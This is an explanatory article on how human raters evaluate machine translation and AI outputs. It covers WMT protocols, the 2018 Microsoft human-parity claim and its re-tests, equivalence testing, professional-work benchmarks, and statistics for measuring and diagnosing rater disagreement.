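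Different raters still disagreed a great deal about which translation was better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, marking errors in two translations side by side, rather than one at a time, raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. Choosing the better translation without marking errors gave 0.24 for both language pairs. This method cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time and ranked the systems stably, but it was less able to pick up subtle differences. A developer who only needs to know which of two versions is better may find the cheaper method good enough, but it will not show what to fix.

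Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, extended side-by-side marking to more than two translations. Raters see several translations of a document together and apply ESA to each. Because the scores are absolute, researchers can rank the systems by a simple average, without correcting for which systems were shown together.

Professional translators tested the method on 97 segments translated from English into Japanese by nine machine systems and one human. For each document, a rater saw one to four versions per screen and eventually saw them all.

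| Versions on screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two raters' scores | Errors marked per segment | Rank of the human translation (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 20 points | 1.9 | 5 |
| 2 | 55 | 19 points | 1.3 | Joint 4 |
| 3 | 54 | 17 points | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 59 | 19 points | 1.6 | 3 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three versions at once, because raters worked fastest and their scores differed least that way. It cut the time per segment by 31%. However, raters also marked fewer errors, and the time per error fell by only 13%, so part of the reduction may come from less thorough work. The drop in marked errors is hard to reconcile with the argument that comparison helps raters catch errors they would otherwise miss, although Song and colleagues did find that raters working side by side caught more accuracy errors in Chinese–English. Showing three versions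 also did not make individual raters more consistent. When they scored the same translation twice, their scores differed by 10.5 points on average, compared with 9.7 when they saw one version at a time.

The human translation's rise from fifth to third is suggestive, but chance could account for it. There were few segments, and when raters saw one version at a time, the human translation was no more than a point behind the two systems just above it.

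Showing several versions together could also bias the scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation's position on the screen made very little difference to its score, and that a strong translation beside it lowered the score only slightly. Most of the raters said they could handle no more than two or three versions at once.

A smaller experiment in the same work tested an inexpensive change. Raters still saw one translation at a time, but they received a tutorial, clearer guidelines and a scale in steps of five with a description of each range. For example, 45–60 meant that the main ideas came across but the text was usable only after substantial revision. The average gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and raters marked more errors (3.5 per segment instead of 2.8), though they took about 11% longer. The descriptions also make the scores more useful to a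 client such as a hospital, which can act on "usable only after substantial revision" more easily than on a score of 52.

### Having a second person check the marks

Even professionals miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had translators review existing error marks, which they could delete, change or add to. The translators did not know whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or a program's.

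Translators who reviewed their own Chinese–English error marks kept 81% of them unchanged and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they kept 62%, deleted 25% and added 59%. The results for English–German were similar. A single reading by a trained translator therefore leaves many errors unmarked, and a low error count may partly reflect a tired or hurried reader.

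To test whether the extra marks improved the evaluation, Riley and colleagues measured how often two separate sets of raters agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. Without revision, the sets agreed 53% of the time for Chinese–English and 57% for English–German. When raters in one set revised their own marks and raters in the other revised a colleague's, agreement rose to 57% and 66%. Since neither set had copied from the other, the increase probably came from raters marking errors they had missed the first time.

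A rater who revises another's marks may trust them too much. Riley and colleagues planted false major errors on words that no rater had marked. The revisers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few raters accounted for much of this, including one in English–German who kept 79% of the false errors. An evaluator can plant a few false errors to find such raters before relying on them.

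Revising a program's marks took less rater time than having two people read everything. It took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German, and it brought raters' marks closer to the doubly checked ones. Raters added about two new marks for every one the program had made, so they were not simply approving its marks. All of them regularly did this kind of work, and less experienced people might add fewer marks and accept more false ones.

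### The 2026 campaign

WMT (2026) planned to change its human evaluation again that year. Raters would compare several translations at once, using a form of ESA, and would rate nearly every entry instead of having automatic metrics eliminate the weaker ones. Machine Translate's conference guide, *WMT26*, lists the organisers' results paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", which suggests that they kept to the plan.

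The material also included speech. The plan was for raters to judge each speech translation against the original video, although systems could work from an automatic transcript containing mistakes. Each text came with instructions, such as to use formal language or keep to a glossary, and a system that ignored them would lose marks even if its translation was otherwise correct.

Rating so many entries is expensive, so WMT planned to decide during the evaluation which systems to rate next. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped to organise WMT, describe ways to do this in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. In one, raters first judge a few items from every system. A program then repeatedly picks a system at random to rate next, with a probability proportional to one divided by the system's current rank. If four systems kept the same ranks throughout,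 the first would receive 48% of the remaining ratings and the last 12%. For the same money, this method ranks the top systems more reliably. It is less helpful to a client who can't use the leading systems, perhaps because of price or privacy rules, and needs to choose between the seventh and the eighth.

The released ratings cover 102,060 items from 48 systems, with more than 561,000 marked errors, almost half of them major. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results for 16 language pairs to assess the team's own entry, a set of translations chosen mostly by automatic metrics from the output of seven models.

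The rankings depended on how they averaged the scores. Their entry came thirteenth of 44 systems when they averaged over segments, but twentieth when they averaged within each document first and then across documents. Machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth to second under the document-first method. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first under both.

Kanojia and colleagues' entry averaged lower when counted by document than by segment because raters saw each spoken document as a single item but rated a software document in up to 37 pieces. Spoken material, on which the entry averaged 63 compared with 87 on software, made up 20% of its rated segments but 66% of its documents. Both ways of averaging are valid, but a client should look at the scores for the kind of material they translate (spoken material for videos, software for menus and error messages)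 instead of relying on an overall rank that mixes the two.

The overall ranks also compare systems that raters had judged on different texts, and human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs. It is fairer to compare two systems only on the texts that both translated. On those texts, Kanojia and colleagues' entry trailed the translations written from scratch by 5.7 points when they averaged over segments and by 11.3 when they averaged over documents.

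### Rating a model's answers

*Contrastive ESA* notes that, outside translation, raters usually compare answers with each other. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, members of the public choose between answers from two models. A single overall preference is quick to give and works for any kind of question, but it has the same faults as ranking. If a parent asks what to watch for after surgery and both answers leave out the same warning sign, one of them still wins. The record of the choice also does not show whether the rater cared about safety, length or tone. Letting raters reject both answers would help when both are bad, but the record still would not show their reasons.

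Raters can instead judge each quality separately. In *FiRE* (2026), three people compared translations from six systems in pairs, choosing the better one for each criterion and then overall. They picked a winner most often on the overall question, so for any given criterion, some overall winners were no better than the loser on that criterion. In those pairs, the overall preference could mislead a client who cared only about accuracy.

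Using separate criteria also lets parents and professionals rate different things. But if the hospital wants one winner, someone has to decide how much extra clarity would justify a given loss of safety, which is the same decision as how much weight to give a major error. When raters give only a single overall preference, each of them makes that decision privately.

A marked list of errors is the most useful result for the client because it shows what went wrong and lets anyone who disagrees with the weights recalculate the score. It suits answers whose content an expert can specify, but works less well for a poem or a word of comfort, where the best answer may have a merit that a list of errors leaves out. Adding an overall score, as ESA does, lets raters record that merit.

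Omissions are especially hard to mark as errors, because a missing warning leaves no words to highlight and a chatbot's answer has no source text to check it against. Before rating begins, the hospital's surgeons would need to list what a good answer must contain, such as the signs of infection and when to come back. Raters could then mark each missing item as an error, along with anything false in the text. The surgeons would also have to decide how serious each omission is, since failing to mention a fever is worse than failing to say that some bruising is normal.

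## Testing a claim that a system matches human professionals

Some companies claim that their translation software is as good as a professional translator, and a hospital that believes them might stop paying for translators.

In March 2018, Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a new system had reached "human parity" on news. Microsoft released the translations and ratings, and within five months two other groups had used the translations to retest the claim. Because the two groups changed different parts of the evaluation, we can work out what produced Microsoft's result.

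### What Microsoft tested

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for a system's translations and their scores for human translations of the same texts. A difference is usually called significant if two equally good translations would produce one that large by chance less than 5% of the time. Hassan and colleagues added that a system at parity can still make errors, and that it may not reach parity on other subjects or in other languages.

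The texts came from WMT's 2017 news test. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations.

The comparison included three sets of human translations: one that translators hired through an agency produced from scratch, one that people made by correcting Google Translate's output, and WMT's own, which was known to contain errors.

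| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Human, supplied by WMT | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The top two scores did not differ significantly, so the system met Microsoft's definition of parity. It also clearly beat WMT's human translation. Whether it matched or surpassed human quality therefore already depended on which human translation it was compared with.

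These averages combine three rounds of rating on the same sentences. Hassan and colleagues ran three more rounds, each on a new sample, and the human translation from scratch scored higher than the system in all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these gaps was significant, so each round counted as further support for parity. If the two translations were equally good, the human one would still score higher in all three rounds about one time in eight. The rounds therefore hardly support parity, and they are only weak evidence that the human translation was better.

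### Texts that were already translations

WMT used to save money by testing both directions of translation on the same texts. Of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test set, 1,000 came from English news that translators had put into Chinese for WMT. Microsoft's system then translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than text first written in the same language, so it should be easier for a machine to translate. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that the sentences first written in Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary than the translated ones.

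In their small experiment comparing translators' and researchers' rankings, described earlier, Toral and colleagues also separated the sentences by original language. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's system, by 0.74 points on a score computed from the rankings. On sentences first written in English, the system scored 0.29 points higher, but the difference was not significant.

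The same people ranked both kinds of sentence, so the raters' expertise cannot explain the change. The texts did differ in other ways, since the Chinese sentences came from 41 short articles and the English ones from only eight long ones. But in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) split Microsoft's own ratings by kind of sentence and found the same pattern.

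| Original language | Human, from scratch | Microsoft's best system |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both together | 68.5 | 69.0 |

Microsoft's tie averaged a human lead on one half of the test with a machine lead on the other. The half originally written in Chinese is the better guide to how useful the system would be, because few clients need English news that was translated into Chinese to be translated back. WMT dropped the reversed texts from its news task in 2019, according to *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020).

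### A sentence that is wrong only in its document

Microsoft's raters saw each sentence on its own. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested what difference this made in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They used only articles first written in Chinese and hired professional translators with at least three years' experience as raters. The raters compared a human translation made from scratch with the machine translation, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. They compared some isolated sentences and some whole articles. Four raters saw the Chinese and judged which translation conveyed its meaning better, while others saw only the translations and judged which was better English.

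| What raters judged | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, isolated sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 74 | 22 | 104 |
| English, isolated sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 |
| English, whole articles | 44 | 57 | 99 |

When professional raters compared the meaning of isolated sentences, they chose the machine translation more often, though not significantly, so hiring professionals did not overturn Microsoft's result on meaning. When the same raters read whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. The change probably came from how much text they saw.

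A later paper by Läubli and colleagues gives an example from a news story about a festival in Hong Kong. Microsoft's system called the event the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A reader who saw only the second sentence would find nothing wrong with the English and might accept the name. Anyone who had also read the first would see that the system had given one festival two names.

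In another article, the system gave one app three names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep names consistent. The same fault in care instructions could make a parent think that one medicine was two different medicines.

The experiment was small, and its raters often disagreed. When judging meaning, one rater called no ties among 50 articles, while another called 15. The statistical test ignored ties, but the same results remained significant when each tie counted as half a win for each side. The test also treated every rating as independent, though more than one rater judged the same article, which makes the result look more certain than it was.

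WMT's 2019 evaluation offers broader support. The later paper by Läubli and colleagues reports that an English–Czech system outscored a human translation in 2018 but scored significantly lower than one in 2019. WMT had both removed the reversed texts and let raters see more context at the same time. Within the 2019 results, however, the human lead was largest when raters scored whole documents, and that difference can't be due to the reversed texts.

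### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A test may find no difference because there is none, or because the test is too small to detect one. Microsoft's definition treats both cases as parity, so a system passes more easily when the company collects less evidence. If raters scored only ten sentences, almost any two decent systems would count as equal.

A test's *power* is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Graham and colleagues calculated that if the better of two translations gets the lower score on 44% of sentences, a test on 110 sentences would detect the difference only about a third of the time, while one on 385 sentences would detect it 82% of the time. The difference between Microsoft's systems and the human translation was about this small on the sentences first written in Chinese.

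Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 ratings for each system, but Graham and colleagues found that the ratings covered only 181 different sentences, of which just 92 were originally written in Chinese. Rating the same sentences repeatedly makes their scores steadier, but it doesn't show how the systems would handle other sentences.

Graham and colleagues also criticised the two re-tests for relying on a few raters who often disagreed, and pointed out that a test on only 55 documents has little power. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk did find a difference between whole articles, so the main worry is that such a small study may have exaggerated the difference. Low power would have been a serious problem if they had found none.

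A company that claims its system matches human professionals should have to demonstrate it, for example with an *equivalence test*. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter, such as 3 points out of 100. The tester then uses the ratings to estimate the gap and calculate a confidence interval, a range of plausible values around that estimate. The two translations count as equivalent only if the whole interval (usually the 90% interval) lies within the margin. A small study will usually fail because its interval is wide, which gives the company a reason to collect more data.

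The client should choose the margin and look at more than the average score. A system could average 3 points less than a human because every segment is slightly clumsier, or because it scores zero on 3 segments in 100 where the human scores 100. In a hospital, those three segments might include a wrong dose.

### Which professional?

Toral and colleagues looked closely at Microsoft's human translations and found missing words, mistranslations and basic errors such as "Take a look of". They suspected that an inexperienced translator had done the work, or that someone had lightly corrected a machine's output.

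For their later paper, Läubli and colleagues bought a new translation from a different agency, which edited it heavily to make the English smoother. When professionals compared whole articles for meaning, they preferred the older human translation to the new one by 64% to 27%, with the rest tied. Both human translations beat the machine by smaller margins. The older one won by 52% to 37%, which was statistically significant, and the new one by 50% to 41%, which was not. Under Microsoft's definition, the machine had therefore matched the new translation but not the older one, even though the two results were close.

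One of the researchers also looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. At least one error appeared in 81 sentences of the older human translation, 103 of the new one and 118 of the machine's. Both human translations had errors in more than half the sentences, so a system could match either one and still make many mistakes. The editing seems to have removed some content from the new translation, since 69 of its sentences had missing words, compared with 56 of the machine's.

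### What document ratings still miss

WMT now shows its raters whole documents, but their scores may still not reflect how well a document holds together. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues tested this in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (September 2026), using English–Korean translations from WMT 2025 by nine machine systems and one human. Ten professional translators rated the translations under ESA. They saw some segments alone, some in a document by a single system, and some in a document the researchers had stitched together from several systems' work. In a stitched document, the terminology, the spelling of a name or the level of politeness could change from one paragraph to the next.

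Across 18,420 ratings, the average score was 85.6 for segments alone, 86.1 for coherent documents and 86.9 for stitched ones. Kim and colleagues ran an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. In matched comparisons, stitched documents scored 1.0 point higher than coherent ones (90% interval −0.04 to 2.05), so the two were equivalent within that margin. Raters also marked about as many errors in each. The systems ranked similarly, but the data could not rule out a larger change in the ranking than the researchers had decided to accept.

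When asked which of two matched passages read like the work of a single, consistent translator, three readers picked the coherent one 87.3% of the time, so Kim and colleagues blame the protocol. ESA collects a score for each segment and averages the scores, so a rater has nowhere to record that, for example, the second paragraph clashes with the fifth.

These results are compatible with the 2018 finding that context changes the verdict. In 2018 the raters chose between whole articles, so an inconsistent name could decide their choice. The English segments at WMT 2025 also averaged about 100 words, so even a rater who saw one alone had several sentences of context. Stitching also makes a document inconsistent but does not create the errors a system makes when it misreads a pronoun.

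The study covered one language pair and one protocol. Still, showing raters the whole text may not be enough for a client who needs consistent documents. The client can also ask raters about each document, such as whether it reads as the work of one careful translator.

### Human translators at WMT 2025

When professionals re-rated translations from WMT 2020, they ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Five years later, human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, reached it in 14 of 16, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. By then, WMT had adopted much of what the re-tests recommended, including professional raters, whole documents and texts first written in the source language, so these results are harder to dismiss than Microsoft's.

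The results vary greatly by language. From English into Icelandic, the human translation was alone in the top group, 20 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was also alone at the top for Japanese. But human translations came in the third group for English into Czech and Russian, and in the fourth for Serbian. The hospital could not have learned from any of these results how a system would do in Somali.

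The organisers warn that good human translations are hard to get even from professionals, especially in 2025 because they had deliberately chosen difficult texts. Different sponsors paid for different language pairs and used different agencies, which may explain some of the variation. The low rank for Serbian might therefore reflect one agency's work more than the ability of Serbian translators in general.

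The human translators also had an advantage on Czech speech. They worked from transcripts that people had corrected against the video, while the systems had only the video and an automatic transcript containing errors. The human translations from Czech still ranked in the second group for both German and Ukrainian.

Raters' tastes can affect such comparisons too. In the 2018 experiment, human translations did better with raters who saw only the English than with those who also saw the Chinese. Läubli and colleagues suggested that most of the raters who saw the Chinese were native Chinese speakers, and so may have favoured the machine's more literal wording. Such raters may mark down a human translator for recasting a sentence to sound natural, even if readers of the finished text would prefer the result.

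Sharing a top group does not establish equality either. In Kim and colleagues' ratings of coherent Korean documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.0 and the human translation 91.8. The two were in the same group, which means the ratings were not enough to tell them apart. Claiming that they were equally good would require choosing a margin and running an equivalence test on the pair.

### The same questions for other professional work

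Companies now make similar comparisons for many kinds of work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or building a spreadsheet. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, systems that carry out a job in many steps, on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do.

| | Microsoft, 2018 | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
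| Who judged? | Bilingual crowd workers | Professionals in the same occupation, who did not know which work was the model's | Human evaluators |
| Against whose work? | An agency's translators | Experienced professionals | The freelancer who did the project |
| What did they see? | One sentence | The full task and both results | The client's brief and the finished work |
| What happened to ties? | A statistical tie counted as parity | The main score adds ties to wins | Work "at least as good" counts as a success |

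Both newer tests judge complete pieces of work, which avoids the main weakness of Microsoft's test, but they still leave out some context. A lawyer comparing two briefs for GDPval does not have to argue the case afterwards, and may miss a flaw that would only come out in court.

Counting ties together with wins can hide a clear preference for human work. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals, but that figure alone doesn't show that it was nearly their equal. Scored the same way on meaning, Microsoft's 2018 translation system would have got 59% on isolated sentences and 48% on whole articles. Professional translators still significantly preferred the human translations of those articles. A client should ask for wins, ties and losses separately.

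On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A rise that large is a real gain in ability, however ties are counted. The score does not show whether the work on the other 59% of projects was useless or needed only a few minutes of repair, which a client would want to know before dismissing its freelancers.

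A second freelancer given the same projects would not score 100% against the first, so 41.3% should not be read as less than halfway to professional quality. In the comparison of two human translations, the new professional translation won or tied only 36% of the time when raters judged whole articles on meaning. To find out how close an agent is to professional standard, the testers would need to have other freelancers repeat some of the projects, then score that work as they scored the agent's.

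## Measuring disagreement and finding its cause

Raters disagreed in almost every evaluation described so far. They may disagree because a rater is careless, is harsher than colleagues, or has a different view of what a good answer is. These causes need different remedies, so a client has to find out how much its raters disagree and then why.

### Correcting for lucky agreement

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters raters when one answer is much more common than the other, because they will then often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic for two raters who sort the same items into categories, corrects for this:

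kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two translators each judge the same 100 pairs of translations. Each pair has one translation from system A and one from system B, and the translators choose the better one. They agree on 90 pairs.

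| | Second translator chooses A | Second translator chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First translator chooses A** | 45 | 5 |
| **First translator chooses B** | 5 | 45 |

Each translator chose A half the time. If they chose at random, both would choose A on 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5) and both would choose B on another 25%, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

In a second test they again agree on 90 pairs, but A is usually better.

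| | Second translator chooses A | Second translator chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First translator chooses A** | 85 | 5 |
| **First translator chooses B** | 5 | 5 |

Each translator now chose A 90% of the time. If they chose independently at that rate, both would choose A on 81% of pairs and both would choose B on 1%, so expected agreement is 0.82. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

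The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. Each translator chose B ten times, but they chose it for the same pair only five times. If B stood for "contains a dangerous error", each translator would have confirmed only half of the other's warnings, and a hospital that saw only "90% agreement" would not know. Still, the translators disagreed on ten pairs in each test, so the drop in kappa does not mean that they became less careful. A client should ask for the table of counts as well as the statistic.

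### Several raters, and scores instead of choices

Cohen's kappa covers only two raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a version called Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone sees every item, and *Krippendorff's alpha* when raters see different items. Alpha also suits scores, because it can count a gap of 40 points as worse than a gap of 5:

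alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For scores, disagreement is usually the average squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement compares ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement compares ratings drawn from all items pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance-level agreement, and can be negative. By convention, researchers want an alpha of at least 0.80 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

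Experts often fall short of this. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered 336 multiple-choice questions about research on microbes and cancer. At least two of them agreed on 92% of the questions, but alpha was only 0.34. Agreement between two of three experts is easy to reach, since it would happen every time if the questions had only two options. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) found that the MQM scores of human raters at WMT 2023 also had an alpha well below 0.667.

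A *correlation* between two raters measures whether their scores rise and fall together. Suppose one rater gives three translations 90, 80 and 70, and another gives them 70, 60 and 50. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the raters never give the same score and alpha is 0. Correlation is enough for a client who only wants to know which translations are better and has the same people rate every system. Alpha is the right choice for a client who will act on the score itself. If the hospital sent everything below 75 to a human translator, it would send one of these translations based on the first rater's scores and all three based on the second's.

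Raters can disagree a lot about single segments and still rank systems reliably, because random differences largely cancel out over hundreds of segments. In Freitag and colleagues' study, two groups of professionals ranked the systems almost alike, but the rank correlation between their scores for individual segments was only about 0.5. This averaging doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whether one particular leaflet is safe.

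### Why figures from different tasks are not comparable

At WMT 2025, all the raters for a language pair completed one set of the same items, and the organisers calculated the correlation between each pair of raters. The table gives some of the results from *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, with the lowest and highest average system scores in the full evaluation.

| English into | Correlation between raters | Number of raters | Lowest and highest system averages |
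|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | 3 | 0.9 and 78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.85 | 4 | 1.7 and 94.9 |
| Icelandic | 0.69 | 5 | 10.5 and 87.5 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 2 | 79.8 and 90.3 |
| Japanese | 0.28 | 40 | 67.8 and 89.2 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 39 | 70.5 and 88.4 |
| Maasai | 0.17 | 4 | 0.5 and 9.8 |

The Arabic raters were not necessarily more careful than the Chinese ones. When translations range from excellent to useless, even rough scores will rise and fall together. If two raters make independent errors of the same typical size, then

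correlation = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of rater error)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose raters' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If translation quality has a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation is 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.90. If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.50, although the raters are equally accurate in both cases.

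In Egyptian Arabic, nine of the 19 systems averaged below 4 out of 100, probably because many wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Raters who noticed this would agree about those systems without having to judge subtle differences, so the 0.96 does not show that they could reliably distinguish the human translation (78.5) from GPT-4.1's (77.0). In Maasai, even the human translation averaged only 9.6, so the scores had little room to vary.

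Ukrainian is a partial exception, with a fairly high correlation despite a narrow range. Individual segments can vary more than system averages do, and the correlation comes from only two raters. The organisers found that speed did not predict agreement either. The Ukrainian raters took 23 seconds per segment and the Chinese raters took 96.

Raters can broadly agree even when their scores correlate weakly. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts gave a model's answers scores close to the maximum, but the average rank correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158. The experts may have agreed that nearly all the answers were good. Reporting the average gap between raters in points, alongside the correlation, would help a client distinguish such agreement from serious disagreement.

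### Careless raters and harsh ones

An evaluator can look for carelessness by including some items twice and checking whether each rater repeats their own answer, but careful raters also change their minds. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia (abnormal cells). Deliberately damaged translations, like those in Microsoft's test, help to distinguish carelessness from uncertainty, because a careful rater should notice the damage even if they change their answers on borderline translations.

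Comparing raters' averages shows which raters are harsher, provided that they judge comparable material. For each language pair, Freitag and colleagues gave six raters about the same number of segments from each system. The English–German raters averaged between 1.69 and 2.45 error points per segment, all within about 20% of the mean. The Chinese–English raters averaged between 3.50 and 6.27, all within about 30% of the mean.

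Differences this large could reverse a result. If the most lenient Chinese–English rater had scored all of the best machine system's translations and the harshest had scored all of the human translation Human-B, the machine would have averaged about 3.6 error points and Human-B about 4.6, making the machine look better. The actual averages were 5.03 for the machine and 3.62 for Human-B. Freitag and colleagues avoided this problem by having each rater score all ten systems' versions of the same documents.

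When raters cannot all see everything, a *Rasch model* can estimate their severity and allow for it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version with several components to study ratings of hateful comments. Applied to translation, with raters passing or failing each translation on criteria such as accuracy and fluency, it would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = quality − difficulty − severity

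Here p is the probability that a given rater passes a given translation on a given criterion. Difficulty is how hard that criterion is to pass, and severity is how reluctant that rater is to pass anything. Suppose a translation has a quality of 2 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of passing it are 2, which is an 88% chance. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1.5, the log-odds are 0, which is a 50% chance.

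Subtracting one rater's equation from the other's cancels quality and difficulty, leaving only the difference in severity. This lets us distinguish a harsh rater from a hard criterion or a poor translation. The raters must have rated some of the same pages, or be linked through a chain of colleagues who did. If one translator rates only the first company's pages and another only the second company's, we can't determine from the scores whether the lower ones came from the rater or the system.

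For scales with more than two marks, the model describes each step up the scale separately:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k

The threshold for mark k is how much harder it is to earn that mark than the one below it.

The basic model also assumes that a harsh rater is equally harsh about everything. One of Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English raters gave a total penalty only 7% above average but penalised fluency almost twice as heavily as the average rater. A single severity figure would not show this, so an evaluator should also check each rater's average penalty for each type of error.

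### Unclear instructions and ambiguous items

Careful raters may interpret the same instructions differently. *Agree to Disagree* (Popović, 2021) examined errors that 15 computational linguists had marked in English reviews translated into Croatian and Serbian. The words marked by two raters overlapped by about 84% for mistranslations but only 35% for omissions. Raters often recognised the same problem but recorded it differently. Some inserted a mark for every missing word, others inserted one mark for a whole missing phrase, and one highlighted the correct words around the gap.

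Popović recommends a rule for marking omissions, which should remove much of this disagreement. She is less hopeful about errors in negation or in phrases that need rewording, because each rater compares the output with the correct translation they have in mind, and these translations differ. To test whether the instructions are the cause, an evaluator can revise them and have similar raters judge a new sample, while another group uses the old ones. If only the group with the new instructions agrees more, the old instructions were probably at fault.

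WMT's Serbian evaluation in 2025 shows how a missing rule can affect a system's score. Serbian can be written in Cyrillic or Latin, and WMT had asked for Cyrillic. When systems used Latin, some raters marked every word as an error, and their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90. A researcher later re-rated 40 documents and found that one of the penalised systems, UvA-MT, was comparable to Claude 4, which had finished well above it. Only one person did the re-rating, but the inconsistent penalties were plain in the original data.

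Some items would divide raters no matter how clear the instructions were. An evaluator can find them by checking whether a second, independent group splits on the same items as the first. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used language models as the second group. In 14 studies where people had sorted texts into categories, it classed a text as clear if two people had agreed about it and ambiguous if they had not. In the more reliable studies, the average agreement between 13 models and another person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with each other on the ambiguous texts.

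Raters may disagree on an item because it is open to interpretation or because it lacks information that would settle the matter. The best evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, for which physicians decided whether a model's answer met a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since the physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65% of cases, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.36. HealthBench's developers put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, probably because their measure gives more weight to the rarer "not met" judgements.

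Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians cut the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so harsh or lenient physicians were not the main cause. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes some ordinary variation in quality, since good answers pass and bad ones fail even when every physician agrees. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as disagreement about particular cases, which overstates how much of the variation such disagreement explains.

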